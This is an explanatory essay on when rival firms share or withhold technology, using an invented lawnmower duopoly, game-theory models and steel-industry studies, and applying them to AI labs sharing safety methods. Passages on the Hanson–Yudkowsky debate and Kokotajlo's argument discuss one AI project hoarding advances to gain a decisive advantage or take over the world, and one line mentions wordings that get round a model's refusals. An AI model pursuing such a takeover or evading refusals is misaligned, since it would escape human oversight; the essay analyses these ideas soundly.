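# Whether competing firms share technology, and what AI labs share about safety

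## What sharing technology between competitors means, and how the question reached AI labs

Competitors share technology when one firm gives technical knowledge to another that sells to the same customers. Firms license patents to rivals, publish methods and let their engineers discuss their work with engineers elsewhere, even though this can strengthen the firms best placed to take their sales. Economists have modeled when each of these choices is profitable. Among people who write about artificial intelligence, the question of sharing came up in 2008, in an argument over whether one AI project could advance faster than the rest of the world by keeping its advances to itself. A narrower question now is whether AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, will share with each other the methods that keep such models from doing harm.

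### Know-how, and who keeps the gain from it

Imagine a country in which two firms, Alder and Birch, make all the lawnmowers. A market with two sellers, each of whose profit depends on what the other does, is a duopoly: when Birch cuts its price, Alder loses buyers or cuts its own. One day a fitter at Alder finds a quick way to balance a blade before bolting it on. The mower shakes less, Alder can use cheaper bearings, and each machine costs $20 less to make. (All figures for the two firms are invented, for illustration.)

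The fitter has found know-how, which is technical knowledge that lets a firm make a product better or more cheaply. Nobody publishes it, and it often consists of what staff remember and have learned to do by hand. If Birch's engineers buy an Alder mower and take it apart, they will see a well-balanced blade but won't learn how to balance one in forty seconds.

Appropriability is the extent to which a firm can keep the gains from an advance it makes. Alder's is high if it can keep the trick secret and low if any mechanic could copy it within a week. A spillover is knowledge that a rival gets without paying for it, whether or not the owner wanted to share it. Heavy spillovers usually mean low appropriability, but if Birch learns the trick and lacks the fitters to use it, Alder still keeps most of the gain.

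### Two meanings of "similar technology"

Suppose that each firm used to make a mower for $200 and now makes one for $180. Anyone who saw only the accounts would say that the two have similar technology, but they could have reached the same cost in two ways.

If both firms have found the blade trick, neither has anything to share. But Alder may have the blade trick while Birch has found a cheaper way to press the steel deck, also worth $20. If the two savings add up, a swap lowers each firm's cost to $160 per mower. Whether it also raises each firm's profit depends on how the two compete, which the formal duopoly models analyze.

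Alder and Birch are at the same level if their useful knowledge is equal in amount or value. Knowing the same things is a much stronger condition, because each firm must know everything the other knows. Birch can teach Alder only what Birch knows and Alder doesn't. If each firm knows ten tricks and they have six in common, each has four to offer, and a full swap leaves both with fourteen. If they have all ten in common, a swap adds nothing. If Alder knows everything Birch knows and more, Birch has no know-how to offer in return, so Alder can only sell its extra knowledge, give it away or keep it.

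"Similar" can also mean that firms' products are alike in design, a sense easily confused with the others. A trick for balancing steel blades is useless to a firm whose mowers cut with nylon cord, so know-how passes most easily between firms with similar designs. Those firms also tend to be the closest rivals, which is part of why Alder is reluctant to share its trick with Birch.

### How knowledge passes, and what labs could pass

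Birch could get the blade trick by any of five routes. Alder might print the method in a trade magazine. This is called free revealing, which means giving know-how to anyone without agreeing on a payment or favour in return. Alder may still hope to gain, for example because bearing makers then produce more of the cheaper type and its price falls. Alder might instead sell the method, or license it for $5 per mower that Birch makes. Under the license, Birch keeps $15 of the saving on each mower, and Alder has to judge whether the fee makes up for facing a rival with lower costs.

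Know-how trading is less formal. A firm passes know-how to chosen rivals and expects know-how in return. An Alder engineer explains the blade to a friend at Birch and a month later calls to ask about deck presses. There is no contract, and the only penalty for a friend who never helps is that he stops getting help. In a closed club, members pool certain knowledge under a standing rule, and outsiders get none of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which six large AI developers exchange safety and security information, is one such club. Leakage happens without Alder choosing to share, as when the fitter takes a job at Birch or Birch's engineers work out the trick by studying the machine.

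Free revealing and leakage both count as spillovers, so the spread of know-how through an industry does not prove that anyone decided to share it. Selling a product does not count as sharing the technology behind it either. Alder sells thousands of mowers without telling buyers how its fitter works, and an AI lab does much the same when it answers customers' queries from a model on its own servers.

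Labs might share safety techniques, evaluations, and reports of threats and incidents, and each has a counterpart among mowers. A safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, or for detecting that it may. One example is training a model to refuse to help build a weapon; the mower equivalent is a handle that stops the blade when the user lets go. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Alder's version is a rig that measures how far a mower throws a stone. Reports of threats and incidents are more news than technique. A mower company might report that users are taping the handle down, or that a blade came off in somebody's garden in May. A lab might warn that attackers have found a wording that gets round a model's refusals, or describe harm that a model has already done.

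Sharing each of these has different consequences for a firm. A better handle may win customers, so Alder loses a selling point by sharing it. The stone test wins few customers by itself and is more useful when both firms use it, because buyers can then compare their products, though Alder's may do worse. An incident report can help Birch avoid the same fault, but it exposes Alder to lawsuits and bad press. A firm could therefore reasonably share one of the three and keep the other two private.

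Unlike the blade trick, all three also give Birch a reason to want Alder to succeed. If an Alder mower maims someone, buyers may become afraid of mowers in general, and parliament may pass rules that bind both firms. Birch suffers no such loss when Alder pays too much for bearings. Between labs, the shared accident cost is the loss one lab suffers when another lab's system causes harm, for example through lost trust or new regulation.

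### Hanson's list of 2008

The lawnmower example comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008 he argued on his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements to itself, and stays secluded until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a few key insights are seldom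 enough to make a tool effective. It also takes thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community of makers and users. In the notation above, an isolated firm has its own *A* but lacks nearly everything else.

On 16 November Hanson asked his readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next generation of a lawnmower or a cell phone, and listed the factors that decide how far the best firm finishes ahead of the others. The printed version lists fifteen, some added at Yudkowsky's suggestion. Several concern how knowledge moves between firms. When information leaks, competitors copy the best firm and the gap narrows. Shared standards help them understand and use the leaked information. When firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. Legal barriers may stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs.

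Only one item on Hanson's list, "sharing deals", concerns firms' motives for sharing. If firms own large stakes in each other, form a co-operative, or share values, each minds less when another wins, so they share more information. For example, if Alder owns 40% of Birch's shares, 40 cents of every extra dollar that Birch earns from the blade trick belongs to Alder. This is the closest the list comes to a theory of sharing. Hanson was trying to explain how unequal the outcome of a race would be, and he mostly treated the flow of knowledge as a given rather than something firms decide.

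Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some that do concern the decision. He suggested that competitors share more when they hold the same values, and when a little more progress brings a little more reward instead of everything going to whoever arrives first. On this view, Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate. Yudkowsky also expected improvements to stay where they were made, regardless of willingness to share, because AI systems of the time differed so much in design that an improvement to one would not work in another.

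Events have favoured Hanson on the question of fit. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the two men's predictions, points out that the field has largely settled on one kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement to it would help with speech, text and images. Commenters disputed another of its verdicts, that what a trained model has learned also passes easily to another model. One objected that a language model can train on another's outputs but cannot take over its internal representations. This objection does not affect the point about transformers, which matters more for know-how because know-how concerns how to build models.

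The question of secrecy is harder to judge. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson had argued that with each new form of economic growth, such as farming or industry, the first group to adopt it gained a smaller advantage over the rest, partly because people had become better at passing on information. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. A reader replied that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, whereas a company can keep AI code on its own server, where outsiders would find it extremely difficult to reverse-engineer. This objection concerns appropriability, and Hanson's historical trend does not refute it.

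### The hoarding project and its need to trade

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later round of the argument, describes Paul Christiano as the successor to Hanson in defending the view that AI progress will be gradual and widely spread. The point about trade came up in reply to *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Daniel Kokotajlo argued there that even if AI changed the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, one project might still gain a large enough lead to be able to take over the world.

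In his toy model, the more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones. A project either hoards each idea, so that others must find it independently, or releases it to everybody. A project that starts ahead and hoards its ideas will accumulate them faster than the others.

A commenter, apparently Christiano (Kokotajlo later credited another line from the same exchange to "Paul"), replied that the model, which allows only for free revealing and secrecy, leaves out trade. The commenter argued that most projects trade for other people's private innovations, and that even the project with the largest hoard must do so to stay competitive, because it lacks what the others are hoarding.

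Kokotajlo asked whether paying cash would count as trade. If it did, the leader could buy what it needed and keep hoarding its own technology for as long as investors or a rich parent company covered the losses, as they already did for some AI projects. The commenter answered that firms let others use their inventions in exchange for money, which buys further inventions, so a project that refuses to sell ends up with fewer inventions than its ordinary competitors. Kokotajlo agreed that this holds in the long run but said a few years of hoarding might be enough.

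Another participant pointed out that a company can avoid the dilemma by selling the use of its AI and keeping the method to itself, as Google does with its search engine. This weakens the commenter's argument as an argument for sharing. The commenter may well be right that a hoarder has to trade with the rest of the economy, but it can buy and sell finished services without sharing know-how with rivals.

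Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in 2021, for a different reason. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project hoards everything, the leader's surplus of ideas grows while its lead in years stays the same, just as two identical cars that speed up along the same ramp three seconds apart get farther apart in distance but stay three seconds apart in time. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources and only 10% in-house, its lead in years shrinks sharply, because the public ideas speed up its followers too. A hoarder's gain therefore depends heavily on how much everyone else shares. He still thought that a single corporation with 30% of the research that mattered would probably be far enough ahead. None of this is based on measurement,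 and Kokotajlo labelled the original post an argument by analogy.

There are four common positions on these questions, two about technology in general and two about safety. The first is that equal rivals withhold technology from each other. Alder would like Birch's deck press, but not if it had to give up its own advantage in blades. The second is that equal rivals trade technology, since each has something the other would otherwise have to spend time and money working out for itself. On safety, some expect labs to share techniques readily, because each lab suffers some of the harm from the others' accidents. Others expect labs to withhold safety techniques like any other know-how, or think that sharing them backfires, for instance because a lab that can borrow its rival's safeguards may release a more dangerous model sooner.

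## The case that equal rivals withhold technology

Equal rivals may withhold technology from each other because sharing it would reduce their own profits. If Alder, a mower maker, shows its rival Birch how to make mowers more cheaply, Birch will make more of them, the price will fall, and Alder will sell fewer mowers at a lower margin. Economists usually model this with Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision, and the price settles at the level at which buyers take the combined output. The model suits industries in which firms must fix their capacity or production run well before they sell.

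### Two mower makers who choose quantities

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers discussed below. Alder and Birch each start with a cost of $200 per mower. The keenest buyer would pay $300, and the price falls by $10 for every thousand mowers the two firms make in total. With money counted in units of $10 and mowers in thousands, the price is *a* minus total output, where *a* = 30, and the starting unit cost is 20. The difference between *a* and the starting unit cost, *A* = 10, measures how much room for profit the market offers before either firm finds an advance.

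Suppose that firm *i* finds advances that cut its unit cost by xᵢ, while its rival's cut is xⱼ. Firm *i* takes the rival's output qⱼ as given and expands until one more mower would add nothing to its profit, which happens at

qᵢ = (A + xᵢ − qⱼ) / 2.

The rival reasons in the same way. Solving the two equations together gives

qᵢ = (A + 2xᵢ − xⱼ) / 3,

and since the margin on each mower turns out to equal qᵢ as well, the firm's profit is

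(A + 2xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 9.

In the bracket, a firm's own saving is multiplied by two, and its rival's saving is subtracted once. Most of the results below follow from these two coefficients.

Now suppose Alder has the blade trick and Birch has the deck press. Each saves $20, which counts as 2 in the profit formula, so a firm with both saves 4. If neither firm shares, each earns (10 + 4 − 2)²/9 = 16, or $160,000. If both share, each earns (10 + 8 − 4)²/9, or about $218,000. If only Alder shares, its cost stays at $180 while Birch's drops to $160, and Alder earns about $111,000 while Birch earns about $284,000.

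| Profit of Alder, Birch | Birch withholds | Birch shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alder withholds | 16, 16 | 28.4, 11.1 |
| Alder shares | 11.1, 28.4 | 21.8, 21.8 |

Alder does better by withholding whether Birch withholds (16 against 11.1) or shares (28.4 against 21.8). Birch faces the same figures, so both withhold and each gets 16, although each would have got 21.8 if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has the same best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

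Both firms can see that they would be better off with a swap, and they would sign a contract for one if they could write it and a court would enforce it. Without such a contract, neither will share its technology first, or trust the other to share at the same time.

### When one firm can sell its advance

Even a one-way gift raises the two firms' combined profit in this example, from 32 to about 39.6. Birch gains more than Alder loses, so Birch could afford to pay Alder enough to cover its loss.

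Suppose Alder has found a saving of size *x* and Birch has found nothing. If Alder keeps it, Alder earns (A + 2x)²/9 and Birch earns (A − x)²/9. If Alder shares it, each earns (A + x)²/9. Sharing therefore lowers Alder's profit by (2Ax + 3x²)/9, which is always more than zero, and raises Birch's by 4Ax/9. Combined profit changes by (2Ax − 3x²)/9, which is positive only when *x* is less than 2A/3.

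With *A* = 10, the threshold is 6.67, or a saving of about $67 per mower. Sharing the $20 blade trick costs Alder $57,800 and earns Birch $88,900, so any fee between those amounts leaves both better off. With a saving of $80, Alder would lose $391,000 and Birch would gain only $356,000, so no fee could benefit both. A saving that large nearly drives Birch out of the market, and licensing it would turn a near-monopoly into an ordinary duopoly, which makes less money in total because the two firms compete the price down.

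Katz and Shapiro (1985) found the same pattern in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, using a fuller game. Two firms compete to develop an innovation, the winner may license it to the other for a fixed fee, and then both sell. Major innovations go unlicensed, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. If at least one of the two firms would refuse to license the innovation after winning it, a firm that would refuse wins, and no license follows.

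In *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, Gallini and Winter (1985) studied how the prospect of licensing affects research. They noted that a license replaces an inefficient production method with a better one and can also spare a firm wasteful research spending. In their two-firm model, the option to license encourages research when the firms' starting costs are close and discourages it when they are far apart. Katz and Shapiro caution that licensing may lower the return to innovating if the licensee captures most of the gain. A firm that can count on buying its rival's discovery cheaply loses less by not making the discovery itself.

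In both papers, equal rivals look more willing to deal than they do in the table of payoffs. These deals are still sales, however, and the 2A/3 threshold applies only to a flat fee. If Alder charged a royalty equal to the whole saving on each mower, Birch's cost of making one more mower would stay the same, both firms would produce as before, and Alder would also collect the royalty. Even a large advance could then be worth licensing, if Alder could count Birch's mowers and enforce the contract. Unpublished know-how is hard to license this way because Birch can't judge what the blade trick is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay afterward.

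### Competition on price

In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices instead of quantities. If their products are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, so two firms with equal costs undercut each other until price equals cost and neither makes a profit.

In the case with a single advance, Alder can make a mower for $180 and Birch for $200. Alder prices just under $200, sells about 10,000 mowers and earns about $200,000. If Birch acquires the blade trick, the price falls to $180 and both firms earn nothing, so Birch would pay nothing for it. No flat fee would suit both firms, however small the advance, whereas under Cournot competition they could agree on any fee between $57,800 and $88,900 for the same trick.

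Swapping two different advances does no better. Both firms' costs fall from $180 to $160, the price falls with them, and buyers get the entire benefit. If Alder shares and Birch doesn't, Birch takes the whole market. Alder could sell its advance to Birch and stop making mowers, but that is closer to selling the business than to sharing technology.

The result depends heavily on identical products. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) cites Wang's (2002) finding that competitors will license to each other if their products differ enough. A gardener who wants an Alder mower won't switch to Birch to save a few dollars, so Alder keeps some margin even when Birch's costs fall. Secrecy is therefore most valuable between equal firms that sell the same product at prices buyers openly compare.

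### Letting firms choose how much leaks

Many models of research assume that a fixed fraction of each firm's findings leaks to its rivals. *A note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1999) instead lets two firms choose how much to share. "Non-tournament" means that there is no single winner, so both firms can cut their costs through research. In the model, the firms disclose none of their information when they choose their research separately, and all of it when they choose it cooperatively, as in a joint research venture.

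The first half of this matches the prisoner's dilemma in the mower table, but the second half needs a correction, because firms that coordinate their research don't always do best by sharing everything. Tesoriere (2008), in *A further note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly*, showed by an example that such firms sometimes do best with minimal spillovers, or with knowledge flowing mostly one way, and gave a sufficient condition for full sharing to be best. One possible reason, based on the licensing arithmetic, is that two firms' combined profit can be higher when one has a large advantage than when both are equally good. *Endogenous Innovation Spillovers and Technology Policy* likewise finds that cooperation is enough to bring about information sharing in many cases, but may not be when the firms are in the same industry and their lines of research are substitutes. An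 agreement to cooperate on research therefore makes sharing between rivals much more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

*Share to Scare* (Jansen 2023) includes a benefit from disclosure that the mower example leaves out. In its model, two firms compete in quantities. Each privately learns its own randomly drawn unit cost, and then both decide simultaneously whether to reveal their technology. There are no patents, and a firm that sees a better technique copies it at no cost and drops its own, so techniques don't add up the way the blade and the deck press do.

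Disclosure then has two effects. The rival may copy the technique, which Jansen calls expropriation. But a rival that learns how efficient the firm is will also expect it to produce a lot, and will cut its own output to avoid pushing the price down further. Jansen calls this the signaling effect.

To apply his formula, again with invented figures, suppose that each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from $160 to $200, that their mowers are identical, and that Alder's cost is $170. There is a 75% chance that Birch's cost is higher, and if so it averages $185. Revealing the technique would therefore cut Birch's expected cost by 0.75 × $15, or $11.25. Disclosure benefits Alder only if this is less than half of the amount by which disclosure lowers Birch's estimate of Alder's cost. If Birch expects Alder to stay silent whatever its cost, silence leaves Birch's estimate at the average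 of $180. Disclosure lowers it by $10, half of that is $5, and Alder keeps quiet. If Birch instead expects Alder to reveal its technique whatever its cost, Birch takes silence as a sign of the highest possible cost, $200. Disclosure then lowers the estimate by $30, half of that is $15, and Alder publishes.

The same firm can thus be right to hide or to publish the same technique, depending on what its rival expects, so Jansen's result for equal firms is weaker than a prediction that they will always keep secrets. If both firms draw their costs from the same distribution, which gives them equal prospects but not the same know-how, there is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone) in which nobody shares. There can also be equilibria in which one firm shares everything or only its middling techniques, but at most one firm shares in any equilibrium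 he describes. Once Birch reveals its technique, Alder's is either worse, which Alder would rather not advertise, or better, in which case Birch would certainly copy it if Alder revealed it.

Changing the rules can lead to more secrecy or more sharing. If firms with the same distribution must commit to openness or secrecy before they know what they will discover, the only equilibrium is for both to commit to secrecy. Sufficiently strong legal protection against copying produces an equilibrium in which both share everything, since each can show its strength without helping its rival. Jansen also looked at techniques that are perfect complements, so that a firm benefits from its own only if it has the other's as well. When each firm decides alone, both conceal everything, because sharing a technique helps the rival and does nothing for the giver. This is much the same reason as in the table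 above.

Jansen cites a survey of companies that work with embedded Linux, a free operating system built into devices, which found signs of both effects. About 80% of the hardware companies and 75% of the software companies said that losing competitive advantage was at least a somewhat important reason to keep code private. About 45% of the hardware companies and 60% of the software companies agreed that they revealed code because good code improves their technical reputation. A wish to impress customers or programmers would explain their interest in reputation just as well as a wish to scare rivals.

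### Sharing before the product reaches the market

In the models so far, a firm has finished its advance before it decides what to do with it. *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (Erkal and Minehart, 2014) examines how firms' willingness to share changes over the course of a research project. In this model, a firm shares by licensing one completed step of research to its rival for a fee.

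Two firms work through the same sequence of equally hard steps. Each pays a running cost while it researches, success comes at random, and neither can sell a product until it has finished every step. Each firm can see how far the other has got, but the follower gets the leader's technology only if the leader agrees. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer to sell the other the next step, and they make the deal if it raises their combined profit. The firm that finishes first has the market to itself until the other finishes too.

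Suppose the project is an electric mower (the figures are again invented). A monopolist would earn $360,000 a year from it, and two competitors would earn $160,000 each. Once Alder has finished and Birch is one step behind, licensing that step would replace Alder's $360,000 monopoly profit with a combined $320,000, but it would save Birch the cost of researching the step. The deal is worth making only if Birch would otherwise spend more than $40,000 a year on that research, so Alder would refuse if Birch were spending $20,000.

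The same two firms would have made the deal earlier. When Alder has completed the first of two steps and Birch has completed none, either might still finish first. Giving Birch the first step raises the chance that one of them soon reaches the market and earns monopoly profits, which outweighs the risk of shortening Alder's monopoly. The firms also avoid paying twice for the same research. With the mower figures, they license the first step but not the second. Erkal and Minehart prove that in projects of two and three steps, as long as the firm that falls behind never gives up, if sharing stops, it does so as the firms get close to the market and doesn't start again.

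The pattern can reverse when competition in the final market is so fierce that a firm that falls behind may abandon the race. Refusing to license the first step may then drive the rival out. If the rival catches up instead, the firms may still license the later step. But fierce competition can also encourage early sharing. If the loser of the last step will drop out anyway, the two firms will never compete in the market, so they can raise their combined expected profit by helping each other finish the research. The pattern can also reverse when the later stage of research costs one firm more than the earlier stage, because sharing the first step moves that firm on to its more expensive work.

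The evidence that Erkal and Minehart cite fits the main pattern. Oxley and Sampson (2004) found that direct competitors in electronics and telecommunications equipment tend to limit their alliances to activities far from the product market. Lerner and Merges (1998) found that most biotechnology alliances began at the earliest stages of research. The biotechnology finding is weaker evidence about equal rivals, because these alliances often pair a small research firm with a large drug company that is better at clinical trials.

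### Advances that firms do reveal

A firm may reveal an advance to discourage a rival. Jansen's earlier paper, *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (2005), isolates this motive by letting only one firm innovate. That firm either cuts its cost or fails to, and if it announces a success, a fixed fraction of the saving leaks to the rival. It conceals a success if more than half the saving would leak, and always announces one if the fraction is below a lower threshold. That threshold depends on how likely the rival thought a success was, because an expected success is less worth announcing. If the odds were even, the threshold is a quarter, and either policy can be an equilibrium between a quarter and a half.

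A firm therefore gains most if it can prove that it has made an advance without revealing how the advance works. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, study firms' announcements that they have applied for a patent. Such an announcement can lead a rival to give up its own research, since the rival may end up infringing the patent. But it also shows the rival that the problem has a solution. When the two firms' research is very similar, one firm's success strongly suggests that the other will succeed too, so the announcement encourages the rival to continue. In their model, the leader then makes no announcement, even under the kind of competition that normally favours disclosure. Using press releases from US firms, they found more patent announcements in industries where competition resembles the quantity-setting kind and where firms' products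 are less alike. They used product similarity as a proxy for research similarity.

Deterrence is therefore a poor reason for equal rivals with similar research to disclose their work. Even when disclosure deters a rival, that rival often learns of an advance but gets little or none of the know-how.

Another exception arises when shared knowledge leads to further advances. In the mower formula, Alder's own saving counts twice as much as Birch's, so a gift of know-how raises Alder's profit if it eventually lowers Alder's cost by more than half as much as it lowers Birch's. The models described above rule this out by treating each advance as final. *Full Disclosure of Knowledge Between Rivals* (da Silva, 2015) drops that assumption. It models two identical firms that create new know-how by recombining old know-how, and each firm controls how much of its own reaches the other. For plausible values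 of how well firms learn, both choose to disclose as much as possible. Full disclosure occurs over a wider range of values if the firms can commit to a sharing policy at the outset, whereas in Jansen's model commitment led equal firms to secrecy. Since both models have equal firms, the difference must come from their assumptions about knowledge. In Jansen's model shared knowledge replaces what the rival had, while in da Silva's firms use it to create more. Which assumption is more realistic will vary with the industry, and da Silva's result depends on parameters that the model takes as given.

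### What "the models predict withholding" means

The prediction applies to a firm that deals with its rival once, decides independently, and expects neither payment nor know-how in return. Such a firm will usually keep a usable advance secret because giving it away would lower its own profit, although Jansen also finds equilibria in which one firm reveals its advance.

A firm loses money by giving a rival its technology whether or not the two are equal. In the mower example, a firm that gives away a $20 saving loses $48,900 if the two are level, $66,700 if it started $20 ahead, and $40,000 if it started $20 behind. Equality matters because each firm is likely to have something the other wants, so if both refuse to share, they miss a gain that both could have had. Under this prediction, equal firms might still license a small improvement or agree to a swap they could enforce.

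These are also proofs about hypothetical firms, but surveys give them some support. Angenendt and Ganglmair note that firms rank secrecy at or near the top of the ways they protect inventions. However, Jansen cites a study in which 70% of a sample of innovative North American manufacturers had published at least one scientific article between 1980 and 2015. Both findings can be true, because a published article may contain little that helps a rival make anything.

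The models leave out some motives for sharing. A firm may give technology away so that more people adopt its standard. Two firms that expect to meet again can punish a refusal to share by refusing the next time, but the payoff table covers only one meeting. The table also leaves out the case in Jeremy Stein's model of conversations between competitors, where a firm can produce a useful new idea only if it has a good idea from its rival to build on.

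## The case that equal rivals trade technology

Equal rivals may trade technology because they expect to deal with each other again. The payoff table for the two mower makers covered only one deal. If Alder and Birch each find something new every year, a firm that takes its rival's advance and gives nothing back must consider what the rival will do next year.

### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

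Suppose, again with invented figures, that every spring Alder and Birch each find a different way to save $20 per mower. A yearly redesign makes the previous year's savings useless, so the same table applies each year. Suppose also that each firm shares until the other withholds, then never shares again.

If Alder cheats by withholding while Birch shares, it gains 6.7 this year (28.4 less 21.8, in units of $10,000). From next year on it loses 5.8 a year (21.8 less 16), because Birch has stopped sharing. Let δ be the value that Alder puts today on a dollar of next year's profit. The yearly losses are then worth 5.8 × δ/(1 − δ) today, and Alder has no reason to cheat if

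5.8 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6.7,

which holds when δ is about 0.54 or more.

Interest alone seldom pushes δ that low. At a rate of 10%, a dollar next year is worth 91 cents now. But δ also depends on the chance that there will be no next round, because one firm may fail or pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the other. At 10% interest, sharing survives only if each firm thinks another round is at least 59% likely. And if both know which year will be the last, neither will share in that year, so neither has anything to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never share at all.

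The punishment also has to last more than a year. If Birch forgave Alder after one year, Alder would gain 6.7 from cheating and lose at most 5.8, so it would cheat however much it cared about the future.

Birch can only punish cheating that it notices. Alder might claim to have found nothing this year, which Birch can't distinguish from bad luck, or it might pass on a method that doesn't work. If Birch takes two years to find out, Alder collects the profit from cheating twice, and the δ needed to keep it honest rises to 0.73. If Birch takes three years, the δ needed is 0.81.

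Even when all these conditions hold, the firms may not trade. If each expects the other to withhold its technology, each still does best by withholding too. Repetition also doesn't help two firms that sell identical mowers and compete on price, because they earn nothing whether or not they swap, so neither has future gains to lose by withholding.

### What steel engineers told their competitors

Engineers at American steel minimills seem to have kept up such an arrangement without contracts. Minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace instead of making steel from ore, and about 40 US companies ran them in the 1980s. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Von Hippel (1988) studied the four largest companies and six others picked at random. He added an eleventh, Quanex, because people at other firms had told him that it behaved differently. He interviewed plant managers and others who knew the production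 process, mostly by telephone.

Interviewees at all the firms except Quanex said that they routinely traded process know-how with other companies, sometimes direct rivals. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. Typically, an engineer with a problem phoned somebody he had met at a conference. That person refused if the answer was vital to his own firm, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later.

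Nobody kept exact accounts, but the interviewees insisted that the trade had to go both ways. Chaparral, one of the four largest firms, closed its plant to competitors that wouldn't let Chaparral into theirs. Quanex didn't take part in the trade because its people thought they had nothing to learn from the other firms, though some of those firms disagreed. Quanex's people also regarded makers of specialty steel as their real competitors, and said that secrecy was normal among those makers.

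Engineers sometimes misjudged which knowledge was vital to their firm. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton because it was the only minimill able to roll a particular shape. That was about half the 1981 cost of making a ton of wire rod, a typical minimill product. The advantage apparently ended when production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, and the firm's sales department was furious.

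Von Hippel could check claims about who had invented what by asking several firms, but he had to rely on their own accounts of trading know-how. Some firms said they tried to trade only with firms that were not direct competitors, though they knew these firms might pass the know-how on. The interviews are good evidence that rivals sometimes trade know-how, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

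Von Hippel explained the pattern with a prisoner's dilemma of his own. A firm earns *R* from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and an extra Δ*R* if the partner doesn't have it. Two firms each start with a different piece. If they trade, each has two pieces and earns 2*R*. If neither gives anything, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. A firm that takes without giving earns 2*R* + Δ*R* and leaves the other with *R*. Both firms therefore earn more by trading than by keeping their know-how secret when *R* is larger than Δ*R*, that is, when using the know-how is worth more than keeping it from the partner.

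If firms never share again with a rival that cheats, the cheat gains Δ*R* once and then loses *R* − Δ*R* every year, so trade holds if the discount factor δ is at least Δ*R*/*R*. If secrecy adds only a tenth to the value of a trick, even firms that care little about next year can trade it. If secrecy is worth more than use, as with the know-how that the steel engineers called vital, no amount of patience is enough to sustain trade.

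Von Hippel and his students reported that aerospace engineers exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was coming up, and started again after the award. A rival could normally work out a method for itself, but perhaps not before the bid was due, so secrecy was briefly worth much more. The evidence is anecdotal, but it is more informative than a comparison between industries because the firms and the know-how stayed the same while the value of secrecy changed. Von Hippel also thought that rivals could gain by spreading some know-how widely, as when chemical companies shared information about the hazards of dioxin.

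### Which requests engineers answered

A larger survey tested whether engineers look after their firms' interests when they answer such calls. For *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, Schrader (1990) wrote to technical managers at US minimills and specialty steel companies and received 294 usable replies, from about two thirds of those he reached. In the previous year, 85% of these managers had received a request for technical information from someone at another firm, and 83% had given some. These figures seem to conflict with Quanex's claim that specialty steel makers were secretive, although they combine minimills and specialty steel companies, so they can't show how the two groups differed.

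Schrader asked half the managers to describe the last request they had granted and the other half to describe the last one they had refused. That let him compare actual decisions instead of what managers said they usually did. Forty-three of the managers he asked about a refusal had not refused any requests, while only three of those he asked about a granted request had refused every one.

The best predictor of whether managers answered a question was whether they expected answering to make the other person more helpful in future. They were also more likely to help people who had strong technical knowledge, and people who could have found the information elsewhere. Friendship made no detectable difference to these decisions, though it may well affect whom people call. Managers were less likely to help a direct competitor or to share information that was important to their own firm. Even so,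 in 29.4% of cases where managers gave information, the two firms were probably competitors, because they sold similar products to the same kind of customer.

The preference for knowledgeable partners gives some support to the idea that equals trade. A firm that falls behind has less to offer, so its engineers find fewer people willing to help them. Schrader also reports that news of uncooperative behaviour seemed to travel fast in the industry. This partly solves the problem of noticing a cheat, and it meant that a firm that cheated one partner risked losing several.

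Schrader's account of steel prices also suggests that the mower table may not fit the steel industry well. In the table, a rival with lower costs makes more mowers, and the price falls. Schrader argues that steel mills have such large fixed costs that they often sell below cost rather than stand idle, and that their prices depend little on the cost of one more ton. A modest saving then widens the rival's margin without lowering the price. Helping a rival improve the quality of its steel is more dangerous, because the rival can then take customers away. If he is right, a steel firm gained little by keeping small cost savings secret, and lost less by sharing them than the table suggests.

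Managers at firms that took part in this trading rated their companies' economic success at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 at firms that did not. This proves little, because the managers were rating their own employers and successful firms may have more to trade.

### Collective invention

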